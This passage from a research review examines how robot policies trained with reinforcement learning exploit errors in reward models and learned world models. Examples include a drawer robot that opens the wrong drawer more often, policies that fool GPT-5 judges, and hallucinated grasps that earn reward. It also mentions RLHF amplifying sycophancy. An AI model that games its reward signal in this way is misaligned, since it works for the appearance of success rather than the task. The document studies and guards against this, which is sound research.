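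### Why the rankings conflict

Lee and colleagues had better results with RoboReward. They trained a different arm on two tasks, using the larger version to grade each rollout once at the end, and included human judgment for comparison:

| Source of reward | Success moving a toy monkey | Success opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
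| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The human row shows how much of the remaining failure comes from the judge. With RoboReward, the arm achieved most of the improvement it made with human rewards on the drawer task, but less of it on the toy task. Each figure comes from only 20 trials.

This contrasts with RoboReward's near-zero results on most of the SOLE-R1 tasks, apparently because the robots started differently. Lee and colleagues began with a policy that had learned from demonstrations, whereas Schroeder and colleagues began with random actions. The reward model in *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also brought almost no success in the SOLE-R1 tests. But in the paper's own experiments, which started from an imitation-trained policy, the model's progress scores improved performance on simulated tasks absent from its training data.

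A policy trained on demonstrations moves in ways that resemble the reward model's training videos, and it sometimes completes the task. A robot that starts with random actions may need thousands of small improvements before it grasps anything, so its reward model has to rank clumsy attempts correctly, as with McKinney and colleagues' relearners. SOLE-R1's large lead may therefore be weak evidence of how well it trains pretrained policies, which is how many developers now use reinforcement learning. When Schroeder and colleagues used SOLE-R1 to steer a pretrained policy in a cluttered simulated scene, success rose from 2% to a median of only 12%, although a reward for final success alone did not improve it at all.

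Some of the other disagreements are harder to explain. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, use an ordinary vision-language model without any reward training. They show it the video so far, state that the robot has completed the task, and ask whether this is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the word "True":

rₜ = ln P("True" | video up to t, instruction)

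A probability of 1% gives a reward of −4.6, and a probability of 90% gives −0.1. The method does not require the model to write a percentage, which many open models do badly.

Chen and colleagues measured how well each model's scores followed the order of the frames in successful videos from 113 tasks. TOPReward scored 0.942 and Robometer 0.858. When Liang and colleagues ran a similar test on their own videos, Robometer scored 0.94 and TOPReward 0.40, with the same 8-billion-parameter model underneath.

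The two teams used different formulas. Chen and colleagues measured whether the scores rise in the right order, and Liang and colleagues measured whether they rise in a straight line. Scores of −8.0, −7.9, −7.8, −7.7 and −0.1 are in perfect order, so the first formula gives 1, while the second gives 0.73. But the choice of formula can't account for most of the difference in results, because TOPReward also reached 0.915 on a straight-line measure in Chen and colleagues' tests. The videos differed too, and small changes in the prompt may have mattered. Chen and colleagues report that wrapping the question in the usual chat format can greatly reduce TOPReward's performance.

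Neither result shows which model would train a better robot. Chen and colleagues used TOPReward to give more weight to the useful parts of recorded demonstrations, which improved a real arm's performance on all six tasks they tried. They did not have a policy learn by trial and error with TOPReward as its reward, and when Schroeder and colleagues did this, the robots learned almost nothing.

How well GPT-5 performs also depends on the test. It came third of 22 models in the grading test by Lee and colleagues, ahead of the smaller RoboReward, yet policies often exploited it in the SOLE-R1 experiments. A model with a low average error can still make a few large mistakes, and a policy can exploit it by reproducing just one of them.

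In each of these comparisons, the team's own model came first, as Dream2Reward did in the microwave experiment. The results may still be right, but teams know how to prompt and configure their own models, and they tend to test what they designed them to do. A developer choosing a judge would learn more from a small trial that uses the intended robot and starting policy, with people checking the highest-scoring rollouts.

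### Newer judges and the limits of perception

Stronger models have succeeded GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, so the counts of 7 and 5 tasks don't establish the limits of what a general-purpose judge can do now. But a newer or larger model isn't always a better judge of robots. In the grading test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 mini had a smaller average error than GPT-5 (0.691 compared with 0.811). Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, but worse on the subset of real successes and failures (1.234 compared with 0.936).

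A judge can misread an image even when it writes out its reasoning. In the SOLE-R1 experiments, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro wrote a short explanation before each score, yet hallucinated success was their most common error. This was true of Gemini-3-Pro even though Schroeder and colleagues had told it to give a low estimate when unsure.

The prompts limited these explanations to a few sentences, so a judge that reasons for longer might do better. But reasoning can't recover what the images don't show, such as a grasp hidden behind the gripper.

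The results for GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro don't show how many of the 40 tasks a robot would learn from a newer judge, or how often it would learn to fool that judge instead. Repeating the SOLE-R1 experiment with newer models would answer both questions if the researchers again measured true success separately from the judge's scores.

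## The drawer robot: rising success and rising wrong-object failures

In the *CriticHack* experiments described earlier, measuring true success separately from the judge's scores would not have been enough to reveal the reward hacking, because the success rate did not fall. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's scores as the reward. After training, the arm opened the middle drawer more often, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by about the same amount.

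### Two rewards for the same drawer

The arm's reference policy was a diffusion policy, a network that refines random noise step by step into a short sequence of movements. It had learned only from demonstrations.

Luo and colleagues sorted rollouts into three outcomes using the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models never received. In a success, the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. In a wrong-object failure, the robot performs the instructed action on an object that the instruction did not name. A rollout counts as one if the task fails and the upper drawer, which starts partly open, ends more than 20 mm further out. In the remaining failures, the robot usually achieves little. Before training, 17.2% of rollouts were successes, 14.1% were wrong-object failures and 68.7% were other failures.

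Robometer received the instruction and eight frames from each rollout, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. Other runs used the simulator's completion signal as the reward. This was the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. Each run practised for 5,040 rollouts. The researchers then tested each trained policy on the same 512 starting conditions as the reference policy.

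| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The rise of 1.6 points with the completion signal has a margin of error of 3.6, so it may be zero. Every Robometer run raised wrong-object failures by at least 9.2 points, and no completion run raised them by more than 4.1. Only 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five would separate them this completely (p = 0.008). Three more runs with each reward also did not overlap. The task, starting policy and learning algorithm were the same throughout, so the reward must have caused the difference.

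Robometer, which had made no false success detections in the earlier bowl experiment, thus encouraged the same mistake as RoboReward. Its published recipe, also used in that experiment, applies a penalty at every step until the model detects success. In a separate set of drawer rollouts, the model detected success in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of actual successes. It also did so about 60 steps earlier in the wrong-object failures, so opening the wrong drawer ended the penalties sooner.

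The effect also appeared, more weakly, with a different drawer layout and a starting policy that had already trained with both reward models. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a version of the completion signal that rewarded progress at every step did not increase wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues compared 2,560 pairs of rollouts, each with one rollout from before the Robometer training and one from after, under the same starting conditions. In 302 pairs, a failure in which the robot had achieved little became a success, and in 189 such a failure became a wrong-object failure. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Most of the new wrong-object failures therefore replaced rollouts in which the robot had achieved little, rather than successes.

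### Trials on a real arm

The researchers then ran the policies, without further training, on a real Franka arm at a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each row below covers 120 trials, and the two rows for trained policies each combine three runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

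The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The evidence for better performance is weaker, because the increase from 13 to 21 successes with Robometer could be due to chance. These trials show that behaviour learned in simulation carries over to a real arm, but not how often the problem would arise if the arm itself practised with Robometer.

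### Why the accuracy check passes

Before using a reward model, a developer would normally check whether it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC on the reference policy's drawer rollouts was 0.850.

This figure combines an easy comparison with a hard one. Robometer scored 0.914 at separating successes from the failures that achieved little, but only 0.539 at separating successes from wrong-object failures. The overall score is their average, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. There were 72 wrong-object failures among 424 failures, or 17%, so

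0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall score would still have been 0.76. For the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes, scoring 0.372 on that comparison, but its overall score was 0.813.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also found that, on a real robot, this measure was a poor predictor of success after training. The correlation was only 0.24, too weak to distinguish from zero in their small sample.

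Robometer's error is specific to the object. When Luo and colleagues rescored the same drawer videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", the average score for every outcome fell below 0.02, so the scores do depend on the kind of task. But with the instruction "open the top drawer", videos in which the robot had opened the middle drawer scored higher on average (0.75) than those in which it had failed and opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward made the same error.

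This confirms the doubt about Robometer's wrong-instruction training pairs, which often differ in the whole scene. Liang and colleagues had tested Robometer by scoring videos against instructions for other tasks, and the correct pairings stood out clearly. But they sampled the tasks at random, so few of the instructions would have differed only in which of two similar drawers they named.

### Why success and wrong-object failures rise together

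Wrong-object failures can increase even when the reward model scores successes higher. A formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why.

Suppose the reference policy produces rollout x with probability q(x), and the reward model gives it the score r(x). Training looks for new probabilities p(x) that maximise

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)].

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference policy. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from that policy, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

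The solution multiplies each old probability by exp(r(x)/β), then divides by the total, Z, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

p*(x) = q(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

To see that this is the best choice, rearrange it as r(x) = β ln[p*(x)/q(x)] + β ln Z and put this into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p*(x)].

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The objective is therefore highest at p = p*.

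This solution is called the exponential tilt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as a belief update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

Under weak optimisation, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome with an old share s and a mean reward m then has a new share of about

s × [1 + (m − M)/β],

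where M is the mean reward over all rollouts. The outcome becomes more common if m is greater than M. It doesn't have to score higher than success, only higher than the average of the rollouts it competes with. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues treat all rollouts as competitors, because a wrong-object failure can replace any other outcome.

The average Robometer score over the reference policy's rollouts was 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, which leaves about 0.18 for the other failures. The following calculation treats the reward as constant within each outcome and sets β to 1:

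| Outcome | Old share | Mean reward | Weight, exp(reward) | Old share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.259 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.823 | 58% |

Successes and wrong-object failures, the two outcomes that score above 0.32, both become more common, while other failures become less common. A developer who tracks only the success rate sees it rise from 17% to 23% and has no reason to stop.

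Luo and colleagues made a fuller calculation from the individual scores, choosing β to match the rise in reward during training. It predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The observed increases, averaged over all eight Robometer runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures, possibly because reweighting can only change how often old behaviour occurs, while real training can also create new behaviour.

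The same condition applies to language models. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that weak optimisation makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than answers that correct the user. They also show that strong optimisation can have the opposite effect, because a few answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest.

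### When success falls

The mean reward matters less as optimisation becomes stronger, because the exponential weight favours the highest scores. The following example is invented but uses the shares and mean rewards from the drawer task. In one version, every wrong-object failure scores 0.61. In the other, a fifth of them score 0.95 and the rest 0.525, which gives the same mean.

| β | Success, equal scores | Wrong-object, equal scores | Success, unequal scores | Wrong-object, unequal scores |
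|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 31% | 38% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 20% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 31% | 1% | 99% |

The two versions look almost the same under weak optimisation. As optimisation gets stronger, the few wrong-object failures that score 0.95 crowd out successes, so success rises and then collapses, as in classical over-optimisation. In the version where all wrong-object failures score the same, success keeps rising because successes score slightly higher than those failures.

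Luo and colleagues observed such a collapse in a simpler set-up. They left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise patterns, each producing its own range of movements. In two strongly optimised drawer runs with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 rollouts. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, though the fall from 10 to 4 could be due to chance. With the completion signal, successes rose to 54 and 58.

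Across 26 settings of this kind, covering two tasks and two reward models, the formula's predicted changes in wrong-object failures also had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. The researchers again matched β to the measured rise in reward, so this tests only how training divides its gains among the outcomes, not how far training goes.

Wrong-object failures rose clearly in 11 of the 20 training runs, but in none of the six drawer runs that used LIV, an older reward model that compares the final image with the instruction.

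### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues used a second task to test whether the formula could predict a result, not just explain one after the fact. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red.

The reference policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Training could easily shift this preference from one position to the other, so a stack with the decoy would mainly replace a correct stack. The score of a wrong-object stack therefore had to be compared with the score of a correct stack, not with the average score of all rollouts.

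With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. The researchers fixed a prediction for each arrangement before training:

| Arrangement | Mean reward, correct stacks | Mean reward, wrong-object stacks | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Wrong-object stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
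| Target in second position, near-red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, training with both decoys | 0.67 | about 0.45 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the arrangement where wrong-object stacks were predicted to increase, training on true success instead of Robometer removed them. In the other two arrangements, training with Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. Training with the same reward model therefore worked well or badly depending on where the cubes stood.

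### A check before training

These results suggest a way to test a reward model with a particular policy before any training:

1. Run the reference policy on a set of test scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

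The check used 120 to 512 rollouts in these experiments, at most about a tenth of the 5,040 in one training run. On a real robot, people can label the videos. In the Franka trials, Robometer gave the reference policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all of that policy's trials, so the check would have rejected the reward there too.

Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of policy, reward and task, and its prediction held in all nine. They made seven of the predictions before training, but already had the results for the other two, the drawer studies that trained on Robometer's success score. Several of the nine are close variants of the same drawer experiment, so the stacking predictions, which changed with the arrangement, are stronger evidence than their number suggests.

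The check predicts the direction of the change but not its size. With the first drawer policy, wrong-object failures scored 0.29 above the average and increased by 10.9 points. With the second, they scored 0.36 above the average but increased by only 3.8 points.

It also requires a judgement about which outcomes compete. When the stacking target stood in the second position, wrong-object stacks scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all rollouts, so the drawer rule would have predicted an increase. Instead, training removed these stacks completely. The researchers avoided this error because they had studied how the reference policy chose a cube.

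### Why milder training and simple penalties failed

Stopping training earlier reduces the harm only by giving up some of the benefit. In the Robometer runs from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 after a quarter of the training. By the end, wrong-object failures had risen by 3.8 points and success by 8.4. This follows from the formula, because a larger β shrinks every change but doesn't alter which outcomes score above the average.

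Distance from the reference policy did not cause the rise in wrong-object failures either. Runs that started from the original drawer policy moved almost equally far from the reference with Robometer and with the completion signal (2.46 and 2.33 nats per decision), but wrong-object failures rose greatly only with Robometer.

Luo and colleagues tried an obvious penalty, which gives no reward if any object that the instruction doesn't name moves more than 1 mm. Of the reference policy's 88 successes, 85 also moved another drawer further than that, so the penalty cancelled the reward for nearly all of them. Successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

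The researchers also considered scoring each video with the correct instruction and subtracting its score for "open the top drawer". This should penalise a robot that opened the top drawer, but Robometer confuses the two instructions. On average, successes would get 0.68 − 0.75 = −0.07 and wrong-object failures 0.62 − 0.60 = +0.02, so the subtraction would make the ranking worse.

Additional labels did help. A small classifier, trained on 384 drawer rollouts with outcome labels from the simulator, gave the second policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.05, below its overall mean of 0.12. Training on the classifier's score alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying that score by the one from Robometer, the general-purpose reward model, brought no further measurable improvement.

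### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues found a remedy that needs no outcome labels. After each simulated rollout, a program restores the scene at each of the eight frames, moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and re-renders the images. Robometer then scores the new images with the same instruction.

If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position and the middle one still shut. The mean score of the reference policy's wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The mean score of its successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The re-rendered reward therefore passed the check.

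Training confirmed the prediction. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly the same changes as with the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, the re-rendered reward eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the images without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

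The improvement also carried over to the Franka arm. Policies trained on the re-rendered reward succeeded in 18.3% of 120 trials. They opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the earlier Robometer policies. These trials took place after the others instead of alternating with them, so a change in conditions could account for part of the difference.

This method needs a simulator that records the position of every object, and a list of the objects that each instruction names. If a robot practises only in a real kitchen, it is harder to edit the video to show a drawer back in its old position. The reset could also cause problems when a task requires moving something that the instruction doesn't mention, such as a cupboard door in front of a cup. If the robot knocks over a glass, the new images show the glass still standing, so the reward model can't penalise the accident.

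Better training data might correct the reward model itself. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene. In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) similarly edited successful videos to show failures, including empty grasps and interactions with the wrong object. If an edited frame comes from halfway through the original task, its progress label is −0.5 instead of 0.5. A reward model that learned these labels well would score a wrong-object failure lower than doing nothing, as the check requires.

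In three simulated tasks, adding the edited failures to the reward model's training data raised the policies' average success from 72.2% to 80.6%. This result is encouraging, but Xu and colleagues did not measure wrong-object failures, which the drawer experiments show can rise along with success. The result therefore does not establish that the policies stopped acting on the wrong objects.

### How far the drawer result reaches

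The main experiments cover two simulated tasks with policies built for each, and only the drawer task has been tried on a real arm. The upper drawer started partly open, which may have made the mistake unusually easy. It is unknown how often a large vision-language-action model would make the same mistake in a cluttered kitchen.

The check also depends on someone naming the failure in advance. Luo and colleagues knew to look for the wrong drawer and the wrong cube. If a developer had grouped all failures together, the drawer failures would have had a mean score of about 0.25, below the overall average of 0.32, and the reward would have passed the check.

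Even if the developer has named a failure, they can measure it only if it occurs often enough. A failure that occurs in 1 in 1,000 of the reference policy's rollouts has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a check of 512 rollouts. Strong optimisation could still make it common if the reward model scores it highly.

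## Training inside a learned simulator that can be wrong

The reset that corrected the drawer robot's reward needs a physics simulator, and it is hard to build an accurate simulator of a real kitchen. Practising on the real robot is slow and costly, because the usual learning algorithms need large batches of fresh rollouts. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained robot policies on video predicted by a world model.

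A policy trained inside a learned world model can exploit that model's errors as well as the reward model's. Jiang and colleagues call a systematic mismatch between predicted and real outcomes a "hallucination".

### How a missed grasp earns a reward

WoVR's world model is a video generator with about 5 billion parameters, adapted to take robot actions as input. It receives the first frame of the rollout, the four latest frames and the next few actions, and predicts a short stretch of video. The policy chooses its next actions based on the predicted images, and the cycle repeats. A small classifier checks whether the predicted frames show success.

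Suppose the robot has to put a banana on a plate, and its gripper closes just beside the banana:

1. The world model wrongly shows the banana rising with the gripper.
2. The false images become input for the next prediction, so the banana stays in the gripper.
3. The policy responds to what looks like a good grasp by moving to the plate and opening the gripper.
4. The predicted banana lands on the plate, and the classifier reports success.
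5. The learning algorithm makes the whole sequence of actions more probable, including the missed grasp.

The classifier judged the video correctly, but the video was wrong. According to *World-VLA-Loop*, world models have particular trouble with failures caused by small errors in the robot's actions. In an example from *WMPO* (2025), an earlier method for training policies in a world model, the model missed the moment when a square part jammed on a stick. Such errors were rare in its validation data, but they could become more common in training if the policy finds actions that produce them.

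### Starting near the critical moment

A long rollout gives the world model more opportunities to go wrong. If each imagined step is faithful with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chances that a whole rollout is faithful are

100 steps: 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

20 steps: 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

WoVR therefore starts some rollouts from recorded frames just before the point where the original policy usually fails. The researchers choose one such point for each task. In the banana example, the world model would start from real images of the gripper approaching the banana, so it would not have to predict the whole approach.

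The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, but contact is harder to predict than an arm moving through empty space. Suppose the grasp is faithful with probability 0.7 and every other step with probability 0.999. A 100-step rollout that includes the grasp is then faithful 63% of the time, and a 20-step rollout that includes it is faithful 69% of the time, so shortening the rollout helps much less than it would if every step were equally risky. The calculation also counts harmless errors, such as a misplaced shadow, and leaves out the policy's tendency to repeat errors that earn reward.

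In WoVR's experiments, removing these shortened rollouts modestly lowered average success on two groups of simulated tasks, from 82.5% to 79.7%.

### Updating the world model as the policy changes

Jiang and colleagues found that, as the policy changed, success in the world model could keep rising while success in the actual environment lagged behind. They therefore paused policy training to collect rollouts from the improved policy and retrain the world model on the old and new data, then resumed.

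They tested the full method on LIBERO, where a physics simulator stood in for the real world, and on two real robot arms. The policies started from imitation learning, with one demonstration per task in the LIBERO results below. All three reinforcement-learning methods in those results used 2,500 rollouts from the physics simulator per group of ten tasks.

| Training | LIBERO (40 tasks) | Franka arm (3 tasks) | AgileX Piper arm (3 tasks) |
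|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 40.5% | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without a world model | 44.6% | not tested | not tested |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 80.0% | 28.9% |

Each real-arm figure covers 90 trials, and WoVR's lead over WMPO on the Piper arm could be due to chance. When the LIBERO policies started from the full set of demonstrations, WoVR raised success from 88.1% to 96.0%.

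A further comparison used 20 of the LIBERO tasks, on which the original policy succeeded 50.0% of the time. Policies trained in a world model built from 1,500 of the original policy's rollouts succeeded 75.8% of the time. Adding 1,000 more rollouts from the same policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. The source of the new data therefore mattered more than the amount, but most of the improvement over the original policy came without the additional rollouts.

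The advantage of training in a world model over training without one may depend on how well researchers set up the baseline. Training without a world model gained only 4.1 points in the WoVR experiments. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave their own version of this baseline a similar number of rollouts, and it gained 15.4 points. In the same comparison, training in WoVR's world model with a different judge gained 17.5 points.

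### Practising a long task in stages

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to three cameras and longer tasks. In the longest, which takes about 700 control steps, two real arms had to position the base of a box, put a phone in it, turn the lid and pass it to the other gripper, and close the box.

Replaying recorded actions in the world model showed where its predictions went wrong. When a replay began at the start of the task, objects could drift or disappear, and the model increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeeded. Replays that started each stage from real images were much closer to the real results.

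WoVR+ therefore starts imagined rollouts at all four stages and rewards completion of the current stage. After training, the robot had to perform the whole task without resets, in 20 trials per method:

| Training | Whole task completed | Final stage completed, if reached |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30% | 6 of 7 |
| Full rollouts, one reward at the end | 50% | 10 of 11 |
| Full rollouts, a reward for each stage | 55% | 11 of 16 |
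| Rollouts starting only at the final stage | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Rollouts starting at each stage as often as full rollouts reach it | 20% | 4 of 18 |
| Rollouts starting at all stages equally often | 75% | 15 of 16 |

The last two methods used the same world model, rewards and rollout lengths. They differed only in how often they practised each stage, so more accurate predictions can't explain the difference between 20% and 75%. The robot also needed enough practice at closing the box.

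WoVR+ also changes how the policy explores, by applying the same random noise throughout each short sequence of actions. Independent random changes to successive joint positions make the arm jitter, which can make the world model's predictions worse. In a simulated bottle task, sharing the noise raised success after training from 74.2% to 91.8%. On six shorter real-robot tasks, the complete method raised average success from 39.2% to 55.8%, with 20 trials per task.

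### Replaying a success under fresh noise

To make a world model reusable for new tasks, Wang and colleagues trained it on other behaviour and used an off-the-shelf vision-language model as the judge. Hallucinations are more likely on unfamiliar tasks, so they added a check that uses the randomness of video generation.

The world model generates video from random noise, so the same actions can produce different videos. Whenever the judge reports success, the system generates a second video from the same actions with fresh noise. If the judge classifies the second video as a failure, the system gives the rollout the average reward of the reliable rollouts in its group. The algorithm learns from reward differences within a group, so the doubtful rollout is neither reinforced nor penalised.

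In an invented example, 30% of a policy's action sequences would really work. The world model shows success for 90% of these and for 20% of the others. After one video, 27% of all rollouts are true successes and 14% are false ones, so about a third of the rewards are mistaken. If the errors in the two videos are independent, the proportions after both checks are

true successes: 0.3 × 0.9² ≈ 0.24

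false successes: 0.7 × 0.2² ≈ 0.03

Only about a tenth of the rewards are now mistaken. But if the world model is always wrong about the same fifth of the failing sequences, all the false successes pass the second check while some true ones fail it, and the mistaken share rises slightly, to 37%. The check also misses cases where the judge makes the same mistake about both videos.

The check raised average success on LIBERO from 49.4% to 52.3% with a world model trained on no data from the target tasks. With a model also trained on ten demonstrations per group of tasks, success rose from 54.5% to 57.1%. Success rose most on the long tasks, by about 5 to 6 percentage points. Generating the second videos made the world-model stage of training take about 1.3 times as long.

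On a real Piper arm, the complete method raised the average success rate over four tasks from 50.0% to 71.7%, with 30 trials per task. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this experiment without the check, so we don't know how much the check contributed on the real arm.

### Giving doubtful predictions less reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to estimate how unreliable each predicted video segment is. For training data, they ran the world model on recorded actions and compared its predictions with the actual recordings. The comparison combined visual features, depth, motion and image quality into a hallucination score, H, between 0 and 1. The network learned to predict H from the generated frames, the actions and the preceding images, so it needs no real recording during policy training. The adjusted reward is

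R′ = (1 − αH) × R

where R is the judge's reward and α sets the size of the reduction. With α = 0.3, a success with H = 0.8 earns 0.76 instead of 1. A failure still earns 0, so even a badly hallucinated success remains more attractive than an honest failure.

The learning algorithm can cancel the reduction because it subtracts the average reward at the same point in the group's rollouts and divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight rollouts earn 0, the eighth gets a normalised score of about 2.5 whether its reward is 1 or 0.76. The reduction matters when the group also contains a reliable success. With rewards of 1, 0.76 and six zeros, the two successes get normalised scores of about 1.9 and 1.3. Without the reduction, both would score about 1.6.

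The network detected hallucinations well in a small test, with an AUROC of 0.94 on 50 video segments that people had labelled. Image quality alone scored 0.31, which is worse than guessing, because the hallucinated segments tended to look better than the faithful ones. A developer therefore can't judge a world model by how realistic its videos look.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with WoVR on 30 LIBERO tasks, without updating the world model in either case. Average success was 63.7% with the hallucination score and 60.9% without it. The score raised success by 8.0 points on the tasks that vary the arrangement of objects but lowered it by 2.4 points on those that vary the goal. Raising α from 0.3 to 1 changed that 2.4-point drop to a 2.2-point gain, so the best α depends on the tasks.

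On a real G1 humanoid robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the original policy in 27. These differences could be due to chance. The detector is a frozen network, so a policy might learn to produce hallucinations that the detector misses, as the robots in Tien and colleagues' study exploited a classifier meant to keep them near familiar behaviour.

In separate ablations, shortened rollouts, replay under fresh noise and the hallucination score each added about 3 points on average. The tasks and starting policies differed, so these figures aren't a basis for ranking the methods, but none of the three methods accounts for most of the improvement from training in a world model.

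### Separating the simulator's errors from the judge's

A higher success rate doesn't show whether a remedy reduced the world model's errors or the judge's. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the total error for one sequence of actions has two parts:

verdict on imagined video − true outcome = (verdict on imagined video − verdict on true video) + (verdict on true video − true outcome)

The first part of the error is the change in the judge's score when the predicted video replaces the true one. The second is the judge's error on real video, which the SOLE-R1 experiments examined. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) similarly separates world-model errors from reward-model errors in a mathematical analysis of how they affect a policy's return.

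Wang and colleagues provide partial evidence about each source. They tested their judge on about 10,000 physics-simulator videos from each group of tasks, and also trained policies with the same judge in different world models:

| LIBERO tasks | Judge's success verdicts that were correct | Gain in success, world model without target-task data | Gain in success, world model with 500 target-task rollouts |
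|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 91% | +0.8 points | +33.4 points |
| New goals | 61% | +8.0 points | +11.2 points |

With new objects, the judge was accurate, but training hardly helped until the world model improved, so the world model was probably the main obstacle. With new goals, improving the world model brought little further benefit, which suggests that the judge was limiting training. The task groups also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

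For a more direct test, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, first checked their judge on physics-simulator videos. They then trained policies in several world models, recorded the actions, and replayed them in the physics simulator from the same starting states. One world model had extra training to match the consequences of actions over several video segments. After 50 rounds, agreement between its imagined rewards and the true outcomes scored 86.2 out of 100, compared with 80.3 without the extra training.

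Agreement rose during training in every world model tested, so the experiment showed no sign of worsening exploitation. However, the agreement score combines false successes with false failures, and the test covered only one task and one training run per world model. On real robots, policies trained in the improved world model succeeded in 51% of 200 trials, compared with 39% for those trained in the unimproved model and 31% before reinforcement learning.

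Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested a world model without a reward model, so the errors they found came from the simulator. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations and ran them on a real Franka arm to see which failed. They then compared the model's predicted images for the failing actions with recordings of the success and the failure. When the model was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, its predictions looked more like the success than the failure in 27 of 30 cases. Fine-tuning it on the altered actions and their true outcomes reduced this to 10 of 30.

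A low rate of false successes can be misleading too. On LIBERO's long tasks, another model in the same study predicted success for only 2.5% of failing action sequences. But it also predicted failure for about 99% of the successful ones, so it had not learned to distinguish successes from failures.

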